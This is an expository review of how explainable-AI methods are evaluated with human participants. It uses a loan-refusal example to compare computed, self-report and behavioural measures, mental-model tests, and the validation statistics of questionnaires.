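# Measuring explainability with people: how evaluations of explainable AI differ and whether they agree

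## AI explanations and the ways to test them

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because a machine learning model that has fitted thousands or millions of numbers to past data may predict well, yet nobody, including its developers, can tell from those numbers why it produced one output rather than another. In this field, an explanation is information that a person receives about why a system produced an output or how it works in general. Researchers have developed many techniques for producing explanations, but how to judge whether an explanation is good is much less settled.

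Lending is one of the field's standard examples, partly because lenders have legal duties to explain their decisions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan, and European data protection law, which requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic" behind certain automated decisions. A lender could try to meet such a duty in several different ways.

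### One refusal, four explanations

Take an invented applicant, Maria, who earns £28,000 a year and wants to borrow £15,000. The bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent. Maria's estimate is 24 per cent, so the bank refuses. A typical applicant earns £35,000, asks for £8,000 and gets an estimate of 12 per cent. Suppose Maria is typical in every other respect, and that someone at the bank feeds the model different mixtures of her details and the typical ones:

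| Income entered | Loan amount entered | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 12% |
| Maria's | Typical | 16% |
| Typical | Maria's | 14% |
| Maria's | Maria's | 24% |

A feature-importance explanation divides the 12-point difference between Maria and the typical applicant among the features, the separate items of information that the model uses. The effect of one feature depends on the others. Entering Maria's income first raises the estimate by 4 points, from 12 to 16, but entering it after her loan amount raises the estimate by 10, from 14 to 24. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, averages over the possible orders, which gives income a weight of 7 points and loan amount a weight of 5. With many features there are too many combinations to try, so the software works from a sample of them.

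A second way to explain the refusal is to show similar past cases. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a system that searches old credit records and displays the five most like the current one. In the paper's sample table, the model had predicted a bad outcome for all five, and four had turned out badly. Maria might see five earlier borrowers with incomes and loans close to hers, four of whom defaulted. Some people find this unfair on principle. One participant whom Binns and colleagues interviewed objected that one person's bad result does not mean the next person will do badly.

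A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision: "Had your income been £35,000, we would have approved the loan." Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define it as a set of inputs whose change would change the decision, with no unnecessary inputs in the set. Maria's refusal has two such explanations, because a typical income alone (14 per cent) or a typical loan amount alone (16 per cent) would have brought her under the limit. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that nobody could work this out from the feature weights, and the table shows why. If the bank's limit were 15 per cent, only the change in income would be enough by itself, and at 13 per cent Maria would need both changes. The weights would be 7 and 5 in every case, because they describe the model's estimate, which doesn't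 depend on the bank's limit.

The bank could also give Maria a written reason, such as "We declined your application because your income is low for the amount you asked to borrow." Large language models increasingly write such sentences. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a fast-growing line of work in credit risk that uses a method such as SHAP to compute the weights and a language model to turn them into prose, because neither loan officers nor applicants read lists of signed numbers. The same paper warns that language models write fluently even when the text has no basis in the weights, and that a groundless reason may persuade people better than the correct one.

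An explanation can give a true reason for a decision and still not help the reader change it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example based on the rules for US public housing, which bar families whose net assets exceed $100,000 and, separately, families that own a home fit to live in. One family fails on both counts, but a language model cites only the assets when explaining the refusal. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals that had more than one cause, and counted 17,859 explanations that cited at least one true cause in full. In 37 per cent of them, no change to the facts cited would have reversed the refusal.

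The housing explanation would pass a test of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system does, but it would fail a test of whether the applicant can act on it. Whether it counts as a good explanation depends on the test, and the choice of test depends on the reader. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank where a loan officer wants to check a recommendation against similar applicants, a refused applicant wants to know what to change, and an executive cares little about single cases and wants to know how the model behaves overall.

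### From an idea to a number

In social science, a construct is the idea that a study is meant to measure, such as how good an explanation is. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into a number.

A gym may want to know whether its new training programme makes people fit. Fitness is the construct it needs to measure. It could ask members to rate how fit they feel after two months, time them over a two-kilometre run, or add up the minutes of hard exercise in the written programme, which requires no members. Each procedure gives a plausible number that can mislead. Members may feel fit because they like the trainer. The run favours people with long legs, and the planned minutes won't make anyone fit if everyone gives up in the second week.

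Binns and colleagues measured perceived justice in their study of automated decisions. They showed participants invented cases, such as refused loans and car insurance prices, either with an explanation or, for comparison, without one. Participants then rated their agreement with five statements on a five-point scale. "I understand the process by which the decision was made" measured informational justice, which concerns whether people receive a candid and thorough account of a decision. Another statement, that the individual deserved the outcome, measured distributive justice. In early trials, people tended to treat every statement as a roundabout way of asking whether they agreed with the decision. The researchers therefore added a plain statement of agreement at the top of the list, so that participants could give that opinion before rating the rest.

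With explanations the step is harder than usual, because researchers also dispute what explainability, the quality they are trying to measure, consists of.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still sets out the same three levels.

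In application-grounded evaluation, real users do real tasks with the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is doctors who diagnose patients with the system's help. At Maria's bank, loan officers would decide real applications with and without the explanations, and the researchers would compare their mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the system's explanations compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person helps with the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive, and experts are hard to recruit, but they directly test how well the system serves its purpose.

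Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Lay people can usually do them, which makes larger samples affordable. Researchers also have more control, for instance to test which explanations people grasp under time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, which is a simulation test, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. An online volunteer who has never worked in a bank could do any of these tasks with Maria's application.

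Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation. A common choice is sparsity, meaning that the explanation uses few features. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach reasonable when a method is still immature, when experiments on people would be unethical, or when earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

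Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that machine learning researchers often improve scores on calculated tests without checking whether higher scores go along with any benefit to users. Calculated tests dominate the papers they surveyed, of which only 11 per cent included a user study. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for such checks. They wanted research on real tasks to guide the design of simplified ones, and evidence that a good calculated score means good performance in real use. They also said that the evaluation should match the claim. A calculation is enough to show that a method computes sparse explanations faster, but a claim to help loan officers should be tested with loan officers, or at least in an experiment on a closely related task.

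### What people say, what they do, and what a computer can calculate

The three levels specify who takes part and in what task, but not what the researchers record, for which there are also three possibilities.

Self-report measures record what people say about an explanation or a system, usually on a rating scale. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), for example, participants read about a loan decision and choose which of two pieces of feedback a bank official could give is more useful to the customer. Experts can also provide self-reports. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), professional underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred the explanations of a specially trained language model to those of a model without that training, on clarity, trust and other criteria. This preference does not show that underwriters make better lending decisions when they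 have those explanations.

Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how often they predict the model correctly, how many of their decisions are right, or how long they take. Self-reports and behaviour can disagree even when both concern the same construct. A person who ticks "I understand how the AI works" shows perceived understanding, while a simulation test measures actual understanding. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 papers with user studies, note that perceived and actual understanding often differ. Trust and reliance can also differ. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is the act of following the system's advice, and a tired loan officer may follow advice that he does not trust. Rong and colleagues report that many studies count how often users agree with the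 model and call this "observed trust"; "reliance" is more accurate.

Computed measures use only the model and the explanation. To score the faithfulness of Maria's feature weights, a researcher could replace each feature with its typical value and see how far the estimate falls. Replacing her income lowers it by 10 points and replacing her loan amount lowers it by 8, so the explanation correctly ranks income first. No person has to see the explanation, so the score doesn't show whether Maria would understand it.

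The usual terms obscure this last distinction. Most researchers call self-report measures subjective and the alternative objective, but they mean different things by "objective". Rong and colleagues use "objective understanding" for behaviour, namely what participants show when they take a test. Moshkovitz and colleagues use "objective metrics" for scores, such as faithfulness, that a computer produces without participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) uses both senses. Its summary of earlier work describes objective evaluations as automated ones that need no human subjects, but the objective metrics in its own results are users' clicks on an explanation and the time they spend on it.

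A bank manager who reads that a method "performed well on objective measures" may conclude that people made better decisions with it, even though the evaluation involved no people. The terms self-report, behavioural and computed avoid this misunderstanding because they show where each number came from.

### Four questions about consensus

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim found "little consensus" on what interpretability is and how to evaluate it. Eight years later Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, wrote that there was still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. Statements of this kind run several disagreements together, and the field could settle some of them while others stay open. It helps to separate four questions:

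1. Do researchers agree that people must take part in the testing?
2. Do they agree on what to measure?
3. Do they use the same instruments?
4. Do different measures rank explanations alike?

Researchers who agree that evaluations must involve people may still study different constructs, such as trust or the quality of decisions. Even those who study the same construct may use different instruments. Among the studies of trust that Rong and colleagues reviewed, some used an established questionnaire called Trust in Automation, while others had participants rate a single sentence such as "I trust the system's recommendation".

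The lack of a standard measure in explainable AI matters because some of the existing measures disagree about which of two explanations is better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared computed measures of counterfactual explanations with people's ratings of the same explanations on three data sets. The correlations were generally weak and varied a good deal from one data set to another.

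A weak correlation between two measures can mean that one of them is poor, or that both work but measure different constructs, as a thermometer and a barometer do, and so need not agree. Researchers cannot tell which is true until they have specified what each measure is supposed to measure.

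## Deciding what explainability means before measuring it

Before the bank that refused Maria can test its explanations, it has to decide what makes an explanation good. Researchers have given at least four answers. An explanation might be good because it has qualities such as accuracy and brevity, because people feel that they understand the system, because they do understand it, or because they make better decisions with it. A test that suits one of these answers can be useless for another.

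### Twelve properties of an explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation, in terms people can understand, of how a model reasons, works or behaves. They drew on earlier writing to identify twelve properties of a good explanation, whose names all begin with "co" and each of which an explanation can have to a greater or lesser degree.

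| Property | What it concerns | A question about Maria's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | Does her income really affect the estimate as the explanation implies? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Do the weights account for the whole 12-point difference? |
| Consistency | Same input, same explanation | Would a second run of the software give the same weights? |
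| Continuity | Similar inputs, similar explanations | Would someone who earns £100 more get nearly the same weights? |
| Contrastivity | Why this outcome and not another | Does it show why the bank refused instead of approving? |
| Covariate complexity | How hard the features are to grasp | Does it mention income, or some obscure combination of figures? |
| Compactness | Size | Does it give two reasons or forty? |
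| Composition | Format and organisation | Is it a chart, a table or a sentence? |
| Confidence | Information about certainty | Does it include the 24 per cent estimate? |
| Context | Relevance to the user's needs | Can Maria do anything with it? |
| Coherence | Fit with what people already believe | Would a loan officer find it plausible? |
| Controllability | Whether the user can influence it | Can she enter a smaller loan and see what changes? |

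A computer can score many of these properties. To test continuity, a researcher changes Maria's income slightly and compares the explanations before and after. Consistency is a concern with SHAP because a different sample of feature combinations can produce different weights for the same refusal.

Some properties conflict. A complete explanation of a large model is long, so completeness works against compactness. *ExSum* (2022) points out that a set of weights that are all zero is easy to understand but wrong. The conflict between correctness and coherence causes more trouble in practice. Suppose the bank trained its model on flawed records and the model learned that people who apply on a Tuesday are bad risks. A correct explanation would cite the Tuesday, and a loan officer would call it absurd, although the fault lies in the model. People also accept incorrect explanations because they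 look sensible. Nauta and colleagues cite a study of heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model. Some looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no access to the model. Viewers who see a neatly outlined bird can easily mistake the outline for the model's reason.

Some researchers whom Nauta and colleagues cite conclude that people are poor judges of explanations. They argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match participants' expectations and penalise methods that reflect the model more closely. That is a good argument against asking people whether an explanation is correct. But people still belong in the definition, because an explanation can only be relevant or plausible to someone.

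### Explanation as a social act

Human-centred research on explanation owes much to the computer scientist Tim Miller, who reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. Miller treats explanation as a social act in which one party passes knowledge to another, choosing what to say based on what the other already believes and wants to know. Nauta and colleagues took their property of contrastivity partly from Miller, who argues that an explanation should account for an event "relative to some other event that did not occur".

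If Maria asks why the bank refused her and not a colleague who also earns £28,000 but wanted only £8,000, the right answer is the size of her loan. If she asks why it refused her and not her sister, who also wanted £15,000 but earns £35,000, the right answer is her income. (The model would put the colleague at 16 per cent and the sister at 14, both under the bank's limit of 20.) The right answer depends on her question, even though the refusal and the model are the same in both cases.

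No score computed from the text alone can show whether the text answered Maria's question. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) argues that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction". Hoffman and colleagues still find it useful to have independent researchers judge an explanation before any user sees it, using a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. They call the result "goodness". They define satisfaction separately, as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system, and measure it with a questionnaire after people have worked with the system. The questionnaire also asks whether the explanation has sufficient detail, which depends on what the particular user needs. An explanation can therefore do well on the checklist but leave users dissatisfied because it doesn't answer their question.

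The two views are easier to reconcile if they apply to different parts of a system. Sokol and Vogt (2024) distinguish three parts, which are the technical components that generate explanations, the material that users see, and the communication between system and user. They want researchers to validate each. They value user studies for judging how a system presents and delivers its explanations, but do not want evaluation to depend too heavily on any one part. At Maria's bank, that could mean checking the weights by computer and testing the refusal letter on applicants.

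### An accurate mental model

People can badly misjudge how well they understand something. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that people systematically overrated how well they understood the objects. A stricter definition of success therefore requires the user's understanding of the AI system, which this field calls a mental model, to be accurate.

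*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) expresses the idea mathematically. It writes κ(X, p) for person X's understanding of a phenomenon p, on a scale that starts at 0 and stays below 1, and defines the effectiveness of an explanation as the change in κ:

effectiveness = κ(X, p) after the explanation − κ(X, p) before it

The result can be negative, for instance when an explainer starts well and then adds something confusing. People can also overestimate how well an explanation worked. In the extreme case, a person reports understanding the phenomenon but has no information about it.

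If loan officers answer 80 per cent of questions about the model correctly after reading an explanation, they may have known most of the answers already from their years in lending. To measure what the explanation taught them, the evaluator needs to test them beforehand or compare them with a group that did not receive it.

An explanation can be correct and still give its reader a false mental model. Suppose the bank's limit were 18 per cent. A loan officer sees Maria's weights, 7 points for income and 5 for loan amount, and has to say whether the bank would have lent her £8,000. He subtracts 5 from her estimate of 24, gets 19 and says no. The model's estimate for the smaller loan is 16, so the bank would have approved it. The weights are correct and account for the full 12 points, but they are averages, and the officer treated the 5 points as the effect of changing only the loan amount.

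How detailed a mental model has to be depends on the task. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar of XAI researchers, Stumpf, Teso and Daly compare a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how its parts work and can repair them. Many people who drive well would fail a test written for mechanics.

Most researchers agree that mental models matter, but they have been slow to measure them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the earlier literature, found few studies that examined them directly. Some studies relied on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental workload. People can find a task easy because they have misunderstood the system, so a workload score is weak evidence of understanding.

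### Better decisions by person and AI together

A hospital or bank that buys a decision aid usually cares most about the decisions people make with it. Stumpf and colleagues define performance as the overall quality of the decisions that the person and the AI make together, and recommend scoring it with the same measure one would use for the model alone.

In one example, a nurse in intensive care has one free bed and several patients who might need it. The nurse chooses a patient, sees the AI's ranking of patients by urgency, and then makes a final choice. Some nurses see only the ranking, while others also get an explanation. The explanation succeeds if nurses who see it choose the most urgent patient more often than those who don't. The AI's top choice is right in 80 per cent of cases, so the study can also show whether nurses catch its mistakes.

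This definition is harder to apply in lending because some outcomes are never observed. If the bank refuses Maria, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. A researcher could use past borrowers, whose repayments are on record, but a lender approved all of them, so the sample would leave out refused applicants like Maria.

Hoffman and colleagues connect all these ideas in a causal chain. They hypothesize that good explanations that satisfy users help them form a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If this chain held reliably, the choice of definition would matter little, because researchers could use the easiest measure in place of the rest. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites contrary evidence from Buçinca and colleagues, who concluded that neither subjective ratings nor tests of people's mental models predicted well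 how effective explanations would be in human–AI teams.

The last column of this table gives a case for each definition in which an explanation succeeds by that definition and fails by another.

| Definition | What counts as success | Usual measure | A case that scores high but fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of the explanation | It is faithful, compact and so on | Computed scores | The complete record of a model's calculations, which *ExSum* calls the most correct explanation in a sense, is so long that no loan officer could form a mental model from it |
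| A feeling of understanding | Users report that they understand the system | Satisfaction questionnaire | A fluent letter blames Maria's postcode, which the model never used; she is satisfied, but the letter is unfaithful |
| An accurate mental model | Users know how the system behaves | Knowledge test or simulation test | A loan officer predicts every output but cannot tell which ones are mistakes, so his decisions do not improve |
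| Better decisions | Person and AI decide better with the explanation than without it | Share of correct decisions | A baffling chart makes officers recheck each file; they catch more errors but learn nothing about the model |

### Understanding the explanation, the output or the model

Even researchers who agree to measure understanding may mean understanding of different things. In a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, the philosopher Timo Speith argued that evaluators should pay more attention to what a person is supposed to understand: the explanation, the output or the model.

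According to Maria's letter, the bank refused her application because her income is "low for the amount you asked to borrow". She understands the explanation once she grasps that sentence. To understand the output, she would have to know why the bank refused this application, which she cannot learn from the letter if its reason is false. To understand the model, she would also have to know how it treats other applicants, such as someone with a high income and a history of missed payments. *See What I Mean?* (2025) uses "understandability" for a quality of the explanation and "understanding" for what takes place in the user.

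Many studies blur these differences. In their survey of 100 papers on interactive information systems, Zhang and colleagues found that some researchers use "understanding" for how well people grasp the system or its output, and others for how well they grasp the explanation. One questionnaire item in the survey is about whether part of an explanation is understandable. Another is about whether people understand why the system marked certain spreadsheet cells as suspicious, which concerns the output. A third, listed under simulatability, is about whether people believe they could give an explanation similar to the system's own. Someone who had memorised the explanation could agree with that without being able to predict any of the system's outputs. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as a feeling of understanding the system, but the first item on their questionnaire is about whether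 the person understands the explanation.

Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions of explainability. Zhang and colleagues found that some definitions concern a model's inner workings, such as its algorithms and decision rules, while others require only reasons for its outputs. They recommend that researchers settle the definition first and let it determine both the design and the measure. If explainability is supposed to build trust, a study needs a validated trust questionnaire and a record of whether people accept or reject the system's recommendations. If it is supposed to help people follow the system's reasoning, participants can think aloud while they use the system. Three of the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed used an umbrella term such as "explainability" for what they measured without specifying which aspect they meant.

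### What the system did, why, and what it will do next

Understanding of any one object also comes in degrees. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, whose 2022 framework Stumpf and colleagues describe, divide it into levels with the help of situation awareness, an idea from research on how people work with complex machines. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening around you, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Applied to AI systems, the levels are:

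1. **Perception:** knowing what the system did. A loan officer knows that the model put Maria's risk at 24 per cent and that the bank refused her.
2. **Comprehension:** knowing why it did so. The officer knows that her income was low for such a large loan.
3. **Projection:** knowing what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would produce a different result. The officer can say what would happen if Maria asked for £8,000.

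After working out which facts the user needs for the job, an evaluator can write test questions for each level. The levels are in ascending order, but a user who scores well on the highest may still score badly on the one below. For example, an officer who has watched the model for years may predict its refusals without knowing why it makes them.

Speith and colleagues go further and describe understanding as a set of abilities, which they group into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. They do this largely because abilities, such as predicting an output, are easier to test than the mental states by which some philosophers define understanding. Different people also need different abilities. In their example of a hiring system, a rejected applicant wants to understand a single output, the manager responsible for the decisions has to know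 how the system generally uses information about applicants, and a developer improving the system has to know how the code implements its decisions.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) turns this view into a formal condition that a person understands something if and only if they have "one or several understanding-related abilities". This is easy to satisfy because Speith and colleagues count recognising what a text means as such an ability, so anyone who can read Maria's letter would arguably qualify. The condition is useful only if the evaluator specifies which ability the user needs.

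### A developer, an auditor and a loan officer

Most published frameworks give little help with that choice. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, complain that earlier frameworks group measures without guidance on when to use each one. They also blame the lack of consensus on researchers proposing new definitions instead of adopting existing ones.

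A common approach is to choose measures by the user's expertise. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier scheme that assigns technical measures such as faithfulness to people who build or analyse models, and measures such as trust and satisfaction to novices. Mangold and colleagues object that experts have feelings and mental limits too. A loan officer is also hard to place, since he may know a lot about lending and nothing about machine learning. The purpose of the explanation seems a better basis for choosing measures.

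A developer at Maria's bank wants explanations that help her find and repair the model's errors, so the natural measure is how much the model improves after her corrections. Stumpf and colleagues insist on a comparison with people who correct the model without explanations, since a model may improve just because an expert spent time on it. In their example, medical experts correct a model that confuses two similar types of tumour, and the researchers then retrain it and test it on new images. Faithfulness matters here because an unfaithful explanation could lead the developer to repair the wrong part. Customers' satisfaction with the explanations matters much less for this purpose.

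An auditor checks whether the model meets some standard, for instance that it doesn't discriminate against women. Speith and colleagues distinguish between a system being fair and people being able to find out whether it is. The developer can work on making the system fair, while the auditor's job is to find out whether it is. For auditors, Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring actual understanding, faithfulness, the stability of explanations across similar cases, and coverage, meaning how many of the model's cases the explanations account for. Coverage matters because an explanation of Maria's refusal alone would reveal little about thousands of other applicants. Stumpf and colleagues consider reliance and the joint performance of person and AI irrelevant, which makes sense because an auditor doesn't take the model's advice. They also include the auditor's self-reported trust, which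 is harder to defend. If the explanations reveal that the model penalises women, the auditor should trust the model less, but those explanations would then fail in a study that treated higher trust as success.

The loan officer does take the model's advice, so the main measures for him are the ones the auditor can ignore: how many of his decisions are right, and whether he follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A test of how well he understands the model matters less. Stumpf and colleagues make that test optional in the intensive-care study, where the situation is similar to his.

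## Asking people to rate explanations

The cheapest way for Maria's bank to find out whether its explanations work is to ask the people who read them. It could print "The explanation was clear" on a feedback form, with five boxes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and collect thousands of answers in a month. Many researchers write such questions for a single study. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) point out in *Perceived System Predictability* that such a question may be good, but nobody has any evidence that it is. Researchers estimate how well a question reflects a construct by comparing the answers with those to other questions about the same construct, so a single question cannot supply this evidence.

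### Five questionnaires

Published questionnaires use several statements to measure each construct. Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale measures how well users feel they understand the system. The System Causability Scale, which Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, measures how much an explanation helps its user understand causes. Many researchers measure trust with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general.

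In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) present a scale for rating features instead of explanations. If a lender tells an applicant that her "character" was too low, she may not know what that measured, even if the rest of the letter is clear. People rate one feature at a time, before anyone has built a model, so that designers can favour the features their users say they understand. Schuff and colleagues' own scale measures how well people feel they can predict what a system will do.

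| Questionnaire | A typical statement | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | The explanation has sufficient detail | Average of eight ratings from 1 to 5 |
| System Causability Scale | I did not need support to understand the explanations | Ten ratings from 1 to 5, added up and divided by 50 |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's trust scale | The system is deceptive | Average of twelve ratings from 1 to 7, after reversing the negative statements |
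| Feature Understandability Scale | I know how a change in the feature's value would change the outcome (from a draft) | Eight or nine ratings from 1 to 5; a group's averages put the features in order |
| Perceived System Predictability scale | There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior | Average of six ratings from 1 to 7 |

Some researchers tested their scales more thoroughly than others. Jian and colleagues chose their statements by studying which words people connect with trust and distrust. Holzinger and colleagues modelled their scale on an older usability questionnaire meant to be "quick and dirty", and Rossberg and colleagues object that both put brevity ahead of validity. The two newest scales went through a much longer procedure.

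### From sixty statements to six

Validation usually begins with experts, who judge whether each draft statement belongs to the construct. One way to count their votes is the content validity ratio, in which N is the number of experts and n is the number who call a statement essential:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If 16 of 20 experts call a statement essential, the ratio is (16 − 10)/10 = 0.6. It is 1 if all of them do, 0 if half do, and negative if fewer than half do. The customary minimum for 20 experts is 0.42, so at least 15 must call the statement essential. Shymanski et al. report that Hoffman and colleagues calculated the ratio for nine candidate questions about satisfaction. Schuff and colleagues used a simpler check. They wrote 60 statements about predictability and had six researchers rate each one for relevance and clarity. After some rewriting, 40 remained.

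Experts can agree on a statement that ordinary people misread, so Schuff and colleagues asked 20 online workers to put each statement into their own words and explain how they had arrived at their rating. Some described a neutral opinion but ticked 5 on the seven-point scale, where the middle is 4. The researchers then labelled every point. After another round with five people, 12 statements remained.

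Rossberg and colleagues also held discussions with laypeople. One participant wanted a statement about whether a feature is fair, because of cases such as postcodes in mortgage decisions. The researchers thought the concern was valid but left the statement out. Someone can understand what a postcode is and why a lender uses it, and still think the lender shouldn't use it.

The next step is factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. It assumes that something unobserved, called a factor, lies behind each group. Rossberg and colleagues recruited 1,440 people, each of whom rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as debt, credit score and the stage of a tumour. They looked for groups in half the participants' answers, then checked that the same groups appeared in the other half, since some statements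 will always cluster by chance. They ended with eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, and in both versions the statements formed two groups.

Researchers also want to know how closely the surviving statements agree with one another, which they usually report as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, alpha depends only on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

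alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Seven statements with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 3.5/4 = 0.875. Schuff and colleagues tested their 12 statements on 200 people and kept six, whose average correlation was 0.804. That gives an alpha of 4.824/5.02 = 0.961, the value they report. Researchers commonly accept an alpha above 0.7.

### What a high alpha leaves open

Alpha rises with the number of statements in a questionnaire. Twenty statements that correlate with each other at only 0.2 have an alpha of 0.83. An alpha of 0.9 is therefore not a mark out of one for the whole questionnaire, though people often read it that way.

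A high alpha can also hide two constructs under one score. Imagine three statements about clarity and three about how much people like the system. Within each set the correlations are 0.8, and between the sets they are 0.3. The average over all fifteen pairs is 0.5, and alpha is 0.86. Something similar may have happened to a trust questionnaire that Schuff and colleagues used in a later experiment, the Facets of System Trustworthiness scale. Its alpha was a respectable 0.78. Another statistic, hierarchical omega, estimates how much of the variation in total scores comes from one factor that all the statements share, and for this scale it was only 0.10. The predictability scale had 0.71. (Such estimates are shaky for short questionnaires, but the gap is large.)

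Even when a single factor explains all the answers, that factor may not be understanding. Suppose Maria's bank sends applicants seven statements about how well they understood its decision, and everyone who got a loan agrees with all seven while everyone who was refused disagrees with all seven. The correlations between the answers would be perfect and alpha would be 1, but the answers would reliably measure only who got a loan.

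To find out what a scale measures, researchers have to compare its scores with something outside the questionnaire. Schuff and colleagues made five versions of an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. In some versions, participants saw few examples, or the system treated the same shape inconsistently. The ratings differed between versions, as they should. The version accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, and six of the ten pairs of versions differed significantly.

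The scale did less well with a real program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. When the researchers added random noise to the program, participants predicted its output less accurately, but their ratings of its predictability did not fall significantly. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people formed their own opinion of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the program, which they could not do with meaningless shapes. If so, the scale accurately measured how predictable people felt the program was, even though they were mistaken.

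### Six constructs that behave like two

Studies often report several ratings, such as satisfaction, trust and perceived understanding, and treat an improvement on each as a separate success. This is justified only if the scales have discriminant validity, which is evidence that they measure different constructs. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) tested for discriminant validity in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* and did not find it.

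Their study compared two ways of explaining why a system had classed a product review as fake or genuine. One highlighted the words that had most influenced a classifier. The other was a short checklist written by a language model, with points such as a contradiction in the reviewer's story. In each of six rounds, 166 people saw a review with both explanations and compared them on 13 statements, such as "The explanation was clearer and less ambiguous". The answers ranged from "Much better Language-based" to "Much better Word-highlighting". The statements covered understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (the mental effort an explanation demands).

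The written explanation scored best on all six scales, and every scale had an acceptable alpha, between 0.71 and 0.88. But apart from cognitive load, every pair of constructs correlated at 0.87 or higher. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust and understandability at 0.97. Cognitive load correlated with the other constructs at only 0.21 to 0.35.

A common test of discriminant validity divides the average correlation between statements from different scales by the average correlation between statements from the same scale. Researchers start to doubt that two scales are distinct when the ratio passes 0.85 or 0.9, and for satisfaction and understandability it was 0.99. By the formula above, the alphas imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the two satisfaction statements and an average of about 0.71 among the three understandability statements. The average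 correlation between satisfaction and understandability statements must then have been about 0.72, so the answers don't distinguish the two scales.

Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap to a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every rating. They may be right, but their answer format would also have raised the correlations. For each of 13 statements per round, participants had to choose between a readable text and a block of coloured words without commentary, rather than rate each explanation separately. Someone who preferred the text could tick the same end of the scale for almost every statement. Only the two statements about cognitive load, such as "It was more mentally demanding to understand the explanation", required the opposite end to express the same preference. Some of the apparent independence of cognitive load may come from participants who failed to switch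 ends.

The study also provides less independent evidence than its number of ratings suggests. Its 166 participants each completed six rounds, producing 996 sets of ratings, and the significance tests treat these as if they came from 996 different people. But someone who likes written text will probably favour it in every round, so one person's six sets of ratings should not be counted as independent.

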